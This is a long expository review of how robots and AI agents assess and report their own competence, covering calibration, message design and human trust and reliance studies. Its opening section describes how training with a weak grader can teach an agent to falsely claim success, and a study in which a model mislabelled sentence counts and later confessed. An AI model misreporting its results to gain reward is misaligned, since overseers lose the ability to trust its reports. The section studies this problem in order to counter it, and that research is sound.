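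Training can teach an agent to misreport its results. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. Suppose a grader reads an agent's report that it has fixed a program, but notices only half the failures. An agent that has failed gets no reward for admitting it, but gets the full reward half the time if it claims success. Training therefore favours the false claim, even though nobody intended to reward it. It might also make the agent's reports too optimistic in general, which testers could easily mistake for poor judgement.

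Rewards can favour accurate reports instead if the trainer knows the outcome. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that the Brier score is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.23 if it always states 35%, and 0.37 if it always states 73%. Training with this penalty works for software with reliable tests, but it is harder when nobody can check whether the work is good, which is also when a person most depends on the agent's own report.

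### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty even when the trainer doesn't know whether the model has done what it was told. After its main answer, the model writes a report, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that took a shortcut can gain by admitting it.

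In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. A careless grader might have accepted the labels. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 22% if the model broke them in 20% of cases, and 7% if it broke them in 60%.

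Another experiment tested whether the method would still work with a bad grader by using a weak model to grade both the main answers and the confessions. Over time, the weak grader rated the main answers higher, while a stronger grader rated them lower. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the grader. This may not hold for a more capable model or for a lie that is easy to tell. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

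The method also depends on developers keeping the two rewards separate. If they used confessions to decide which answers to penalise in later training, they would again be rewarding the model for hiding its mistakes. They can still use confessions to find faults in the training tasks or to alert a person.

OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, caused by ambiguous instructions or by the model's failure to detect its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't make a model report a mistake it hasn't detected. A reviewer that overlooks the missing identifier in the library catalogue could honestly report no mistakes in its review and still give the change an 85% chance of working.

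## Turning a self-assessment into a message

An honest and accurate estimate can still be useless to the person who hears it. Suppose the parts-fetching robot calculates that it has a 30% chance of lifting a bin without dropping it. Its designers have to decide whether it tells its partner the number, the reason or what she could do about it. They also choose how much detail it gives, when it speaks and through which channel. These choices affect each other, because a warning that she must act on within seconds is too short to list causes. Frequent reports also demand her attention, and *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns that a flood of questions and requests will overload an operator.

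### Answering a spoken question

One way to avoid unwanted reports is to let the person ask. Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, describe a system that answers spoken questions about a task before, during and after it. They built it into DIARC, a robot architecture that stores the robot's beliefs as logical statements and its actions as scripts. Their example is a script for dancing:

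| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Needed at the start | Both arms lowered and the head facing forward |
| Steps | Seven in all: lift and lower the arms, turn the head left, then right, then back to the centre, and lift and lower the arms again |
| Needed throughout | The robot is standing |
| Result | The robot has danced |
| Success probability | 0.9 |

When a person asks about dancing, DIARC treats having danced as a goal state and searches the robot's scripts for one that reaches it. If it finds one, it extracts the steps and checks that the robot can perform each one. It then looks for a recorded success probability for the whole action. A newly learned action has no record, so DIARC multiplies the probabilities of its steps, using 0.5 for any basic action the robot has never tried.

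Frasca and colleagues demonstrated this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Before performing a dance, the robot said it knew how to dance, listed the seven steps and gave its probability of success as 0.9, which the researchers had set in advance. When they paused it partway through, it correctly reported that it was looking right, had just looked left and would look forward next. DIARC found these answers in a tree that records the status of every step. After the dance, the robot gave its probability of success as 0.91667.

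The researchers don't give the formula for this update. One rule that fits counts the original 0.9 as 4.5 successes in five attempts and adds the new success, giving 5.5 / 6. Whatever the rule, one dance provides far too little evidence to justify five decimal places, and "about nine times in ten" would have been just as informative to the person.

DIARC's answers during a task also have limits. If someone asks for the probability of success halfway through, DIARC gives the figure for the whole task, including the steps already completed. A question about the current step can have several correct answers, because going to the break room includes opening a door, which has steps of its own. DIARC answers with the top-level step, and Frasca and colleagues expect longer tasks to need a more flexible rule. They demonstrated that the system can answer such questions, but did not test whether its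 probabilities were accurate or whether people understood them.

### What multiplying the steps can hide

Suppose the parts-fetching robot has never delivered a bin, but has succeeded in 80% of its attempts to lift bins and 80% of its attempts to carry them. DIARC would multiply these figures and report a 64% chance of delivering a bin. This is correct if the two steps are independent, meaning that success at lifting doesn't change the chance of success at carrying.

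The two steps may not be independent. Suppose both succeed whenever the robot's camera lens is clean and fail whenever it is dirty, and the lens is clean 80% of the time. The steps then succeed or fail together, so the robot delivers 80% of its bins. The estimate of 64% is also wrong for every bin, because the chance is 100% with a clean lens and zero with a dirty one. The robot's partner would be much better off knowing that the lens was dirty.

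The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the carrying record comes from bins that a person placed firmly in the gripper. When the robot lifts a bin itself, half of its successful lifts leave it with a weak grip, which cuts its chance of carrying the bin to 40%. It then carries 60% of the bins it lifts, and delivers 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all bins. Multiplying gives the correct rate here because the 60% comes from bins the robot has just lifted itself.

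Once the robot has a record for the whole delivery, DIARC uses that instead of multiplying. The errors therefore mostly affect new tasks, which are the ones a person has most reason to ask about. The default of 0.5 also makes the answer for a new task depend on how the designer divides it. An untried movement gets 50% as a single action but 12.5% if it is divided into three. If the Nao had never tried any of the dance's seven steps, it would have reported a chance of less than 1%.

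Frasca and colleagues acknowledge that DIARC records success without accounting for the surroundings, although picking up an object is harder in clutter than on an open table. They propose having the robot simulate new tasks before it answers, which would require accurate models of the objects involved.

### Explanations from assumption checkers

DIARC reports a probability without a reason. A robot with alignment checkers can give a reason because it already tracks which of its assumptions hold. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich use fixed templates to turn this information into three statements. The robot lists the violated assumptions, then gives its probability of success, and finally says what that probability would have been if a named assumption had held.

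To calculate the last figure, the robot changes the output of one checker, leaves the others alone and runs its prediction model again. In the researchers' example, a simulated robot that was arranging blocks listed five violated assumptions and gave itself a 5% chance of success. It added that the chance would have been 75% if "setup_grippable" had held, which apparently means that it could grip the blocks it had to put in place. About five seconds later this assumption did hold, and the robot's estimate rose to about 75%. It then reported that the figure would be 90% if "scatter_reachable" held as well. (The second message still lists "setup_grippable" as violated, which contradicts the researchers' own account.)

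Cao and colleagues don't explain how the robot chooses which assumption to name in the last statement. It could try correcting each violated assumption in turn and name the one that raises the probability most. But if a block is both face down and out of reach, correcting only one problem may not raise the probability, so the robot would need to test combinations. Five violated assumptions have 31 possible combinations. A computer can easily check them all, but a person wouldn't want to hear the result for each one.

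The figure of 75% is also a prediction from past correlations. The researchers trained the model on 47 runs, and changing one checker's output can produce a combination that never occurred in those runs. The rise to 75% in the example supports the prediction in only one case. On the 19 test runs, the model's ordinary predictions had an AUC of 0.916 and a calibration error of 8.6%, but these scores don't measure how well it predicts what would happen if something changed.

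To evaluate the explanations, Cao and colleagues read samples from the test runs at moments when the probability changed sharply. They judged whether the messages helped them understand what was happening and what would happen next. They acknowledge that they already knew what a name like "hasPossession" meant because they had written the checkers. Nobody else judged the messages, and they leave a user study and the use of language models to write clearer sentences to future work.

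### How people read numbers and words

The robot could give its partner the same assessment in four ways:

| Format | Message |
|---|---|
| Number | "I have a 30% chance of lifting the bin." |
| Verbal category | "I'm unlikely to lift the bin." |
| Reason | "I can't reach the bin's handle." |
| Request | "Please turn the bin round." |

A verbal category is easy to say, but people disagree about what it means. Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020), in *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, asked 297 native English speakers to match 16 phrases, such as "likely" and "almost no chance", with percentages. Many of the test sentences were about self-driving cars. The researchers could predict the exact percentage a person would give for a phrase about half the time, and could get within ten points about 80% of the time. They could predict which phrase a person would choose for a percentage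 only about a quarter of the time. People reliably distinguished only between chances above and below 50%.

"Probably not" caused particular trouble. When the researchers asked about "certainty", their model's best prediction for it was 30% in a sentence about driving but 70% when the phrase stood alone. Some people may have thought they were being asked how sure the speaker was that the event wouldn't happen. Bartneck and Moltchanova therefore advise against negative phrases and recommend giving a number along with the words, although they did not test that combination.

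Words can also carry information that a number lacks. According to *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties*, people associate verbal probabilities with uncertainty that can change and numbers with uncertainty that can't. If people interpret robots' reports the same way, a partner who hears only "30%" might think the odds are fixed, even when turning the bin could improve them.

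A number is ambiguous if the robot doesn't state what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from a source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer. Similarly, if a robot reports 85% confidence in delivering a bin of screws, its partner could be unsure whether 15% of the bins will fall or 15% of the screws will be missing.

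Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw one chatbot answer. Some answers came with a high or low confidence rating, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a very small gap for such different confidence levels. The gap did not depend significantly on the format. The participants had no chance to learn how reliable the confidence ratings were, whereas a robot's partner would see how often its warnings were right.

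### Reasons and requests

Giving a reason for a failure helps people find out what went wrong. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 non-experts a simulated robot that failed to move objects in a kitchen, and asked them to identify the cause and the remedy. Some got no explanation, some were told only which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"), and some were also told why ("because the object is hidden from view"). Two more groups each got one of these explanations plus the last step the robot had completed.

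People who learned why the robot's action failed improved significantly more at identifying causes than those who learned only which action had failed. They also improved more at choosing remedies than people who got no explanation, but the researchers report no significant advantage in choosing remedies over people who learned only which action had failed. The fullest explanation, which gave both the reason and the last completed step, worked best overall and was especially valuable for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see.

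Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write these explanations from the robot's internal state. In an office it had not trained on, it produced exactly the right explanation 82% of the time on average. People did about as well with its explanations as with handwritten ones, but each group had only 12 to 15 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The researchers had also chosen the network, out of ten, that performed best on the same 12 office scenes they showed participants.

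If a robot only explains why it can't do a task, the person still has to work out what to do. Requesting a specific change removes that step, if the person understands the request. In a method called inverse semantics, the robot chooses the wording most likely to make a listener take the right action. For example, if there are two bins on the table, it would predict that "turn the bin" might fail and say "turn the green bin" instead.

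However, the same message can work better for some listeners than for others. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested written help requests in an online game whose tasks included steering a robot and connecting its parts. People wrote the requests, and the researchers gave the same ones to listeners who had the relevant labels or controls on screen and to listeners who didn't. Listeners with this information succeeded in 76.2% of trials and those without it in 47.9%, even though the writers knew what information their listeners might lack.

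In the repair task, the parts had invented names such as "Vornak". Uninformed listeners succeeded more often when the request also described a part's shape or colour. The gap was smaller for requests from language models (success rates of 73.9% and 57.5%), but Ekpo and colleagues collected those results separately and don't claim that the models wrote better requests. Listeners couldn't ask questions in either study. "Please turn the bin round" might work better in a workshop, where the robot's partner can ask which bin to turn.

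A clear request can also put people off. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), participants rated the clearest of three request styles as the least polite, and it made them the least willing to help. They were significantly more willing after a playful request. But when people failed to help after the playful style or the third, "Care", it was because they hadn't fully understood what the robot wanted. Charm matters more when a robot asks passers-by for help than when it asks someone who is waiting for its bins.

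### Speech, displays and movement

According to Norton and colleagues, speech suits short messages that need an immediate response, while a display is better for complex or spatial information, or anything the person will need to look at again. But displays can also confuse people. In focus groups reported in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a table used plus and minus signs to show the direction of each uncertainty, and participants wrongly thought the signs cancelled each other out.

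A robot's body movements can help people predict its actions without making them more confident in their predictions. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 210 people watched videos of a robot and predicted its next action. With no signal, they were right about 14% of the time. Body movements improved their accuracy but slightly lowered their average confidence, from about 4.7 to 4.2, while speech and text each raised it above 5.5. Confidence was highest, at about 6.1, when the robot used both, and it fell when signals conflicted. The experiment tested predictions of where the robot would go, not how well it would perform, but it suggests that a robot should put an important warning into words even if it also gestures.

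A gesture of doubt is also hard to tell from other gestures. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that researchers seldom distinguish low confidence from curiosity, fear or withdrawal in a robot's movements. In one line of work, a robot arm used hesitation to negotiate with a person reaching for the same object. If the parts-fetching robot hesitated over a bin, its partner might think it was letting her go first.

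Augmented reality can mark the exact object a robot is referring to, for example by projecting a symbol onto a tool. Norton and colleagues describe such uses but don't compare their effect with that of speech or a screen.

### One message, written badly and well

Norton and colleagues propose measures for the message itself, separate from whether the person understands it. Suppose the parts-fetching robot has a 30% chance of lifting the green bin, and would have an 80% chance if its partner turned the bin round. Here is a bad way to tell her:

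> "I may fail at the task you assigned me. My confidence is about 0.31 because the assumption `setup_grippable` is violated."

And a better one:

> "Please turn the green bin round, because I can't reach its handle. I have about a 30% chance of lifting it now, and about 80% if you turn it."

Communicability is the share of a list of possible attributes that the robot can express. The list includes six kinds of information: probability, references to the scene, alternatives that would improve the odds, the robot's internal rules, effects on later work, and how new the task is. If this robot can express only the first three, its communicability for information is 3/6. The score is the same for both messages because it measures what the robot can express, not what a particular message contains.

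One measure of a message's complexity is comprehensiveness, the share of what the robot can express that the message includes. The bad message contains only a probability, so it scores 1/3. The better one also refers to the bin's handle and offers an alternative, so it scores 3/3. Abstraction is the level of detail. The bad message gives the probability in too much detail and the cause in terms only a programmer would recognise.

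Simpler measures give a designer no reason to prefer the better message. Both messages have 29 words if each figure counts as one word. Norton and colleagues suggest measuring clutter in speech by comparing the number of different words with the total. The bad message has 26 different words and the better one has 25, so the bad one is slightly less cluttered by this measure. They also recommend adding people's own ratings to readability formulas, which ignore context, and the same advice applies to word counts.

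Efficiency covers how long the robot takes to convert its assessment into a message, any delay before it starts to speak, and how long the message takes to deliver. At 150 words a minute, with the figures spoken in full, the bad message takes about 14 seconds and the better one about 12. The better message saves more time through its word order than through its length. The partner can reach for the bin after its first six words, which take less than three seconds, whereas after hearing the whole bad message she still has to ask what the robot needs.

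## What people do with a robot's self-assessment

A clear message is only useful if the person acts on it. The hypothesis behind most experiments on self-assessment is that an accurate report makes people rely on a robot when it will succeed and take over when it will fail. People can get this wrong in two ways. Overuse is leaving a task to a robot that will fail at it. Disuse is taking a task away from a robot that would have succeeded. (Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on automation, called overuse "misuse".)

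The hypothesis assumes that the person would do better than a failing robot. If the parts-fetching robot has a 40% chance of lifting a bin and its partner, who has hurt her back, has a 20% chance, she should let the robot try. Good delegation therefore depends on how accurately she judges both her own ability and the robot's.

### Trust in words and in action

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a robot or watch whether they hand over control to it. The two measures may give different results. A tired operator may let a robot drive even though she rates it as unreliable, and an operator who enjoys driving may take over from a robot she rates as reliable.

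*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* measures trust in action by the control proportion:

Control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

One measure of how much a person relies on a robot is the number of moves the robot makes minus the number the person makes, divided by the total. It is 1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, it is 20/40 = 0.5. A person who relies on the robot appropriately should have a high figure on tasks the robot can do and a low one on tasks it can't, so a high figure isn't good in itself.

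### An online navigation experiment

The same study recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could let it drive itself, steer it with buttons or abandon the task, and could switch between driving modes at any time. The map showed only the area near the robot and the places it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it drove itself.

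Each person did about eight tasks. In half of them, the robot reported its confidence before starting, using one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". Some people had a robot that calculated its label from simulated runs, while others had one that picked its label at random. The robots also differed in how well they drove. Some followed their planned route, and others moved at random half the time.

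People with informed reports failed significantly less often than people without reports. The paper gives an effect size of 0.22 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, but its test statistic (19.8 over 904 tasks) implies only about 0.15. Better driving had a larger effect, with a V of 0.35. The test treats the tasks as independent although each person did several, so it overstates how certain the result is.

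When the robot gave a report, fewer tasks failed but people also abandoned more of them, so successes didn't necessarily rise as much as failures fell. The bonus scheme made abandoning tasks sensible. People started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for a crash, 3 for abandoning the task and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Someone who expected to steer for 30 moves would lose as many points as by giving up, and would still risk a crash. In a real mission, an abandoned delivery might be nearly as bad as a failed one, or far better if the robot was expensive.

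People also steered the robot significantly more when it reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than when it reported "good" or "very good". They still let it drive itself on some tasks with poor ratings, though much less often. These results are the clearest support for the hypothesis, because they show that people adjusted their reliance from task to task.

The study also found that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Each person received only about four reports, and nobody told them that some robots chose labels at random, so they had little chance to discover this. The researchers left the random reports out of their statistical comparison of failures, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the accuracy of the reports and how much from a general reminder that the robot might fail.

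*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) also reports better performance, better-informed choices about who should drive, and increased trust. The project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under a single study of 155 people, so these results aren't an independent replication.

### Why stated trust hardly changed

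After each group of tasks, participants rated the robot's reliability and capability. Informed reports raised both ratings slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.25 for reliability and 0.06 for capability). The statistics imply increases of roughly 0.05 and 0.11 standard deviations, while better driving raised the ratings by 1.0 and 1.13. The increases weren't significant even though the test seems to have counted each survey several times. It has about 599 degrees of freedom, but 155 people answering twice would have completed only 310 surveys.

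The researchers suggest that people may have rated how well the robot drove and ignored how well it judged itself. Average trust is also a poor test of whether accurate reports help, because they should raise trust in a capable robot and lower it in a weak one. Suppose people rate their trust in each of two robots at 60 out of 100, though one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 30%. If accurate reports change the ratings to 85 and 35, the average stays at 60 even though people now judge both robots much more accurately.

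Israelsen and colleagues use similar reasoning about an earlier experiment, in which people supervised a simulated doughnut delivery with or without self-confidence reports. Trust rose only slightly with the reports. The researchers take this as a sign that people had reasonable expectations of a robot with a difficult job, and weren't reassured simply by getting a report. The small change could also mean that people mostly ignored the reports. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare each person's trust with how well the robot did on each kind of task.

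### The same accuracy with better self-assessment

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested the quality of self-assessment more directly, using two image classifiers that were each right 80% of the time. One used the probability it assigned to its chosen label as its confidence, which was a poor guide to whether the label was right. The other had an extra network trained to predict whether the label was right.

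For each of 50 images, the classifier stated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to label the image herself. She saw the classifier's label and confidence only afterwards. Eight people worked with both classifiers in the first round. At 80% accuracy, each classifier would get about 40 images right and 10 wrong, so the results can be expressed as disuse and overuse:

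| Average per person | Poor self-assessment | Good self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse: person took over an image it would have got right | 9.4 of 40 | 4.1 of 40 |
| Overuse: person let a mistake through | 4.8 of 10 | 2.4 of 10 |
| Accuracy of the team | 90% | 95% |

Better self-assessment roughly halved both kinds of error. People also reported about 34% more trust, a difference of 1.93 standard deviations, although the classifiers were equally accurate. In a second round with eight other people, reported trust was about 52% higher, and the improvements in reliance and team accuracy were again significant.

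Poor self-assessment also lowered the team's score in the experiment. The team got 100 points for an image if the person stepped in only when necessary, and 0 if the person took over needlessly or let a mistake through. The averages in the table work out to about 72 points with poor self-assessment and 87 with good. A person who never helped would have scored 80. If wasted effort matters as much as a wrong label, people working with the poor self-assessor would have done better to do nothing. If only the labels matter, their help was still worthwhile, because it raised accuracy from 80% to 90%.

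All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where Warmsley and colleagues work, and all had experience with AI. They may have learned more quickly than most people would which classifier's requests to believe. The researchers also tested only two methods of self-assessment, so they can't show how accurate a report has to be before it helps.

### Wrong and overconfident reports

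Warmsley and colleagues modeled their experiment on an earlier one by Ingram and colleagues, which found that showing a classifier's confidence did not increase trust. People based their trust mainly on the classifier's accuracy. Warmsley and colleagues think the confidence figures were the problem, because the earlier classifier also used the probability of its chosen label as its confidence. Their own results fit this explanation, but their classifiers asked for help as well as showing confidence. The request may have mattered more than the number, since it came before the person had to decide.

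The navigation experiment may include some overconfident robots by accident. According to the paper, the robot calculated informed reports by simulating its planned policy. If it did this even when half its moves were random, its reports would have been too optimistic. Separate results for these robots could have shown how long people keep relying on a robot that repeatedly overestimates its ability, but the paper doesn't give them.

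People may also follow a robot they suspect is wrong. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot's information contradicted a person's memory. Participants were more likely to follow the robot, and most often explained the conflict by assuming the person had forgotten or overlooked something. Many who suspected a malfunction or interference by someone else were still likely to follow its recommendation. They trusted it too much whether its communication was more or less transparent, so telling people more about a system doesn't always make them more careful.

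*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence an AI system reported. For a person who is right 60% of the time, this shift improves calibration if she is 90% confident and the AI reports 70%, but worsens it if she is 65% confident and the AI reports 80%. This affects delegation because she has to compare her own chance of success with the machine's, and hearing the machine's estimate changes her estimate of her own.

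People can ignore good advice because they overestimate their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which 249 people worked with an AI adviser. Those who overestimated themselves tended to reject recommendations they should have accepted. An accurate report won't stop a person from rejecting a robot's help if she believes its estimate of an 80% chance of success but wrongly thinks that she would succeed 95% of the time.

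Longer explanations aren't a reliable remedy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also describes a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In Warren and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people hardly responded to a bare confidence rating, which suggests that such ratings may have too little effect.

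*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several ways to improve people's reliance on language models. Only one method, giving advice from which people had to work out the answer themselves, produced a significantly better change in confidence after people had relied on the model appropriately than after they hadn't. With the other methods, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had relied on the model appropriately.

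### Physical robots and reports during the task

In the navigation experiment, the robot reported only before each task. Conlon and colleagues later demonstrated a wheeled robot that updated its report when its observations no longer matched its predictions. When someone put a cardboard box in its path, the robot stopped, reassessed the task and reported "very bad confidence" in reaching its goal. The supervisor steered it round the box and gave back control. The robot then reassessed the task, reported "very good confidence" and finished the route by itself.

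The paper's first author supervised all ten runs of this demonstration. He knew how the robot worked and what its reports meant, so the runs show that the system works but not whether other people would use it well. He also had video from the robot's camera. A supervisor who can see a box blocking the path may not need a confidence report to know that the robot is stuck. The report would be more useful if the supervisor were busy with something else or the problem didn't show on the video.

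Delay could reduce the benefit further. When a reassessment takes 46 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre a second would travel 23 metres while its supervisor relied on the old report. None of these studies gave people accurate but late reports to measure the effect of the delay.

In a later study, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people worked with a physical robot that updated its predictions as it explored an area. The researchers wanted to know whether the robot's reports helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. The paper gives no results, but the design addresses an important gap, because a person who has to watch a robot constantly gains little from its autonomy.

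Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, used online videos to study how people react to a real robot. They jammed the robot's gripper and filmed it responding in five ways to an instruction to pick up a container called a caddy. Twenty people watched the videos and rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to rely on the robot in each one.

| Robot's response | Result | Average trust |
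|---|---|---|
| Tries without acknowledging its failure | Fails | 2.33 |
| Tries, then admits that it can't pick up the caddy | Fails | 2.73 |
| Tries, then explains that its gripper is jammed | Fails | 3.82 |
| Warns that it can't pick things up, then follows an instruction to scoop | Succeeds | 4.01 |
| Warns that it can't pick things up, then suggests scooping and does it | Succeeds | 4.53 |

Participants trusted the robot that explained its failure and the two that gave a warning significantly more than the robot that stayed silent or the one that only admitted failure. Admitting failure without giving the cause didn't increase trust compared with silence. The robots that gave a warning also completed the task, so the study can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of success. The effect of the explanation is easier to isolate, because two robots admitted failure and only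 one of them gave the cause. Participants had watched a researcher jam the gripper, so they knew the explanation was true. An explanation they couldn't check might increase trust less.

### From short experiments to real work

The participants in the navigation game risked only a small bonus. A supervisor who could lose an expensive robot or injure someone might take over far more often, regardless of what the robot reports. She might also read the reports more carefully. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

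Its participants also had little time to learn from the robot's mistakes. In the gearbox workshop, the robot's partner might hear 50 reports in a day. If ten warnings in a row turn out to be false, she may start ignoring them, and if a month of confident predictions comes true, she may stop checking. Four reports are too few to show either habit. Novices may also rely more on a robot's label because they have no other way to judge it, whereas an experienced operator might notice that the robot's wheels sound wrong.

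The informed reports were probably better than a working robot could produce. The simulated robot calculated them with a model of the same grid it was about to cross, while a robot in a disaster area wouldn't have an exact map of the craters. This could make reports look more useful than they are. On the other hand, participants only had to watch the robot, so they might have noticed some problems without a report. Warmsley and colleagues point out the same limitation in their experiment, in which the person and the machine did the same job. A report could be more useful to someone supervising several things at once.

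### Testing whether a person understood

Delegation alone doesn't show whether a person understood a report. She may understand that a robot will probably fail and still let it try because she is busy. Norton and colleagues sort measures of human understanding into three levels, which come from Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness. For a robot that can't reach the handle of a green bin, an evaluator could test them like this:

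| Level | Question for the robot's partner | Answer that shows understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What did the robot report? | It has about a 30% chance of lifting the green bin |
| Comprehension | Why is the chance so low? | The handle is out of reach |
| Projection | What will happen if you turn the bin round? | The robot will probably lift it |

A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Someone who remembers the 30% but doesn't know the reason for it may remove some screws to make the bin lighter. Someone who knows that the handle is out of reach may still not realise that the next bin, which faces the same way, will cause the same problem.

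Das and colleagues tested comprehension in their kitchen experiment by asking people why a robot had failed. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* tested projection by asking people what a robot would do next. Participants in the navigation experiment took a quiz on the instructions before they started, but the main results are about what they did and how much they trusted the robot.

An evaluator could score a person's projection the same way as the robot's self-assessment, by asking her for a probability of success before each attempt. If the robot's estimates have an AUC of 0.9 but her predictions after hearing them have an AUC of 0.6, much of the information has been lost between them, and the designers should change the message. If her predictions also have an AUC of 0.9 but she still leaves the wrong tasks to the robot, the cause is more likely to be her workload or incentives.

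### What a robot can learn from being overruled

A robot has to infer from its partner's behaviour what she understood, because it can't test her after every message. Norton and colleagues group the measures for this stage much as they group those for the robot's self-assessment, since both sets evaluate the task and the teamwork. The robot has to decide whether to rephrase its message or reassess the task.

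Warmsley and colleagues used a rule that let a classifier learn from a person's interventions. In their first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold of 50%. The threshold fell by five points if the person refused a request and rose by five if she helped without being asked. For example, a classifier that is 45% confident about an image asks for help. If the person refuses, the threshold drops to 45%, so the classifier won't ask about the next image if it is 47% confident. If she labels that image anyway, the threshold goes back up to 50%.

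This rule adapts to what the person does, even when she is wrong. If she refused ten requests for help and gave no unrequested help in between, the threshold would fall to zero, and the classifier would stop asking for help even with images it was likely to get wrong. The rule would then have adapted to her overuse of the classifier. It also treats every refusal alike, whether she disagreed with the request, didn't notice it or ran out of time.

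In the second round, the researchers replaced the rule with a network that used the classifier's confidence and an estimate of the person's trust to predict whether she would help. On held-out data from the first round, the network was right about 84% of the time for the classifier with good self-assessment and 83% for the other. Going by the averages in that round, always predicting "no help" would have been right about 77% and 71% of the time. So the network learned something about when people help, but a prediction that a person will help isn't evidence that the machine needs help.

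Another network produced the trust estimate, with a typical error of about two points on a scale of 100. Its inputs included whether the classifier's label was right, which a person who reviews every image can supply. But if a robot's partner takes over halfway through a lift, her intervention hides whether the robot would have succeeded, as happened with the drone pilot.

A robot can still treat unexpected behaviour as evidence of a misunderstanding. Suppose it warns its partner that it will probably drop a bin, and she tells it to go ahead. From past experience, it estimates that people miss 20% of its warnings. People who miss a warning tell it to go ahead 80% of the time, compared with 10% for people who understand the warning. The chance that she missed this one is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 67%. The robot should repeat the warning before it lifts the bin, since this takes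 only a few seconds. If she confirms the instruction, she may have accepted the risk, or she may know something about the bin that the robot doesn't, and it can ask her which.

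## Assessing a team of several robots and people

A supervisor who sends out several robots needs to know how likely the team is to do its job, and she can't work that out from the robots' separate reports. Norton and colleagues count estimating the team's chances as self-assessment too, because their definition covers the teams a robot may join as well as the robot itself.

Suppose three robots each report a 90% chance of reaching a remote site, and each is perfectly calibrated. All three must arrive if each carries a different part for a repair, but one is enough if they all carry the same medicine. If the robots fail independently, all three arrive with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and at least one arrives with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. If instead they fail only in fog, which stops all of them and occurs on 10% of days, both probabilities are 0.9.

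A shared cause of failure therefore makes the repair more likely to succeed and the medicine less likely to arrive. Each robot still succeeds 90% of the time, so its own record doesn't show whether it fails alone or with the others. The supervisor needs records of which robots failed together.

Most teams fall somewhere between these extremes. *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper on groups of language-model agents, gives a simple formula for combining them, which also works for the robots:

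P = (1 − ρ) × P(independent failures) + ρ × P(shared failures)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two members' failures.

| Correlation | All three arrive | At least one arrives | None arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A correlation of 0.1 hardly affects the repair, but it makes a total failure to deliver the medicine 11 times as likely. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) underestimates this problem. It claims that 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could reach 3.4 errors per million even with a correlation of 0.99, but its own formula gives an error rate of about 5% at that correlation. Reaching 3.4 per million would require a correlation below 0.0001.

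### How often language models fail together

Shared failures are easier to measure in language models than in robots, because researchers can give many models the same questions. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model observed the same teammate. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Most of the excess came from teammates that were hard for every copy to read, and mixing different models doesn't remove that shared difficulty.

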